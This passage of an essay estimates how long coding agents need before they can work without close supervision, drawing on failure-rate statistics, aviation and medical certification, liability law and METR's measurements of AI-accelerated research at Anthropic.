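| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 years |

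One failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, so a team that had one failure in its 3,000 trials would need about 4,700 in all.

Models are soon replaced. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A small team that checks ten results a week would have about a hundred by then, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3%. If the team starts again with every model and releases continue at that pace, it will never have good evidence of 99% reliability.

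The objection is that a track record consists of trials, and many trials can run at once. Seven full-time reviewers could check 3,000 results in two and a half months. A company with millions of users could afford that for every model, and customers could share the results. But the trials would have to resemble the customers' work, because 3,000 successes on short Python functions are weak evidence that a model will be reliable on a payment system.

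Some evidence also still applies when the model changes. The proof checker, the tests, the limits on access and the procedure for undoing changes stay the same, so a team can build a record for the whole arrangement. A new model may not behave as well as its predecessor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. A team could keep using an older model whose record it knows, but it would fall behind.

More reviewers don't help with failures that take time to surface. If a security flaw typically stays hidden for a year, a company that replaces its model every three months will have replaced it four times by the time the flaw is found. Very low failure rates are also impractical to verify. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to self-driving cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence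 that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Aviation regulators are even stricter, requiring that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through experience would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 82 years for 10,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. The need for a track record therefore supports an estimate of a decade or more only where people demand extremely low failure rates or where harm appears late. Ordinary software with a reliability target of 99% or 99.9% would need months of organised testing.

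### Certification, liability and habits

Since experience cannot prove airliner software safe, aviation authorities also look at how a company developed it. The main standard, DO-178C, requires the makers of the most critical software to trace each requirement to code and tests, and to show that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. DO-178C appeared in 2011, 19 years after its predecessor, and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognised it in 2013. If the next revision takes as long, it will appear in about 2030.

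An old standard can still allow new tools. Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, a company must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable. An agent that hasn't been qualified may draft the code as long as people and qualified tools carry out every required check. A supplement from 2011 also lets formal proofs replace some of the tests. The rules are a much greater obstacle to an agent that does the checking itself, because qualification applies to a fixed version of a tool, and a model that changes every few months would have to be requalified after each change.

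Regulators can adapt within a few years, as they have in medicine. At the end of 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit power to approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. Two years later, the agency issued its final guidance on such plans for devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can now update the AI within the approved plan without a new application for each change. These plans cover AI inside a device rather than AI that wrote its code, but a similar arrangement could cover coding agents.

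Much of the delay in deploying self-driving cars was technical, so they are weaker evidence of slow institutions than they seem. California allowed tests without a human driver in 2018, when few companies were ready for them. In August 2023 it let Waymo and its competitor Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later it suspended Cruise's permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. A company can thus lose years of trust in one incident, especially if people doubt its honesty afterwards.

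Most software needs no licence. The museum can put an agent's code on its website today, and someone can already be held legally responsible for it. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects, even if nobody can prove negligence. Whether an employee or an agent wrote the faulty line makes no difference to the injured person. The Linux kernel project similarly requires a person to review AI-written contributions, sign them off and take full responsibility for them.

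Such rules make collaboration possible now, because nobody has to decide whether an agent can be at fault. They also keep a person in charge of every important change, however good the agents become. Lo's workmate would need different rules, or a company willing to insure against its mistakes, because it operates with little supervision.

Habits have changed much faster than the premise assumes. Most professional developers began using coding agents within about two years. Education is slower. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, though working developers can retrain sooner. In ordinary software, the greater danger may be that people rely on agents before they have good reason to.

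### AI that does the missing research

All these delays might shrink if AI did the research. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the central finding: the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. The result surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

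In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes fully on its own.

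An experiment that METR published in July had less impressive results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models trying to speed up the training of a small language model, a public contest in which volunteers had already broken the record many times. People needed about $2,500 worth of work to gain each further 1% of speed. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The agents were better value than people only for small improvements, on budgets of at most $3,300. Newer models have come out since, and the volunteers had already used up the easier ideas.

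A twofold speedup at Anthropic would not halve the wait for trustworthy assistants. METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, but much of the missing research concerns intent, oversight and judgment. Suppose the research would take ten years without AI, with half of that time spent on work that AI can speed up and half on user studies, waiting for hidden faults to appear, and agreeing on standards. Doubling the speed of the first half would cut the total to 7.5 years, and making it ten times as fast would cut the total only to 5.5. The even split is just an illustration, but some slow work will remain under any split.

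The forecast also already includes part of the speedup, because METR's recent doubling times reflect whatever help AI has given AI developers. Halving the 18 months would count that help twice. Only further acceleration would shorten that period. METR saw no obstacle that would clearly prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

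Companies also have to direct the research at the right problems. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area there. The added work should help with honesty and oversight, but faster progress in capabilities means models change more often, leaving less time to build a track record for any of them.

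### Which software would have to wait

The premises about nines, checking and intent all apply to software in general, but only the one about nines comes with a measured rate. At that rate, a dependable working day is less than three years away on tidy tasks, or up to about four and a half if the risk of failure declines during a task, as some analyses suggest. On the messier work at OpenAI, the same rate gives five to eight years, and a decade only at 99.99% reliability. Checking and intent are reasons to expect the longer end of that range, particularly for large programs that people have to maintain for years, but they don't establish ten years as a minimum.

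Many teams can also manage with less reliable agents. If the museum tests its endpoint on a copy of the website and can restore the old version in a minute, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time may be good enough. Agents are already good enough for some jobs. The team would need a more reliable agent to change the payment system without review.

The premises about track records and institutions matter most for software in aircraft, medical devices and other systems where a rare failure can kill people or cause irreversible damage. In these systems, they can justify waiting a decade or more before an agent works without close supervision, even if the technology is ready much earlier. An agent whose work passes through the existing checks can start sooner.
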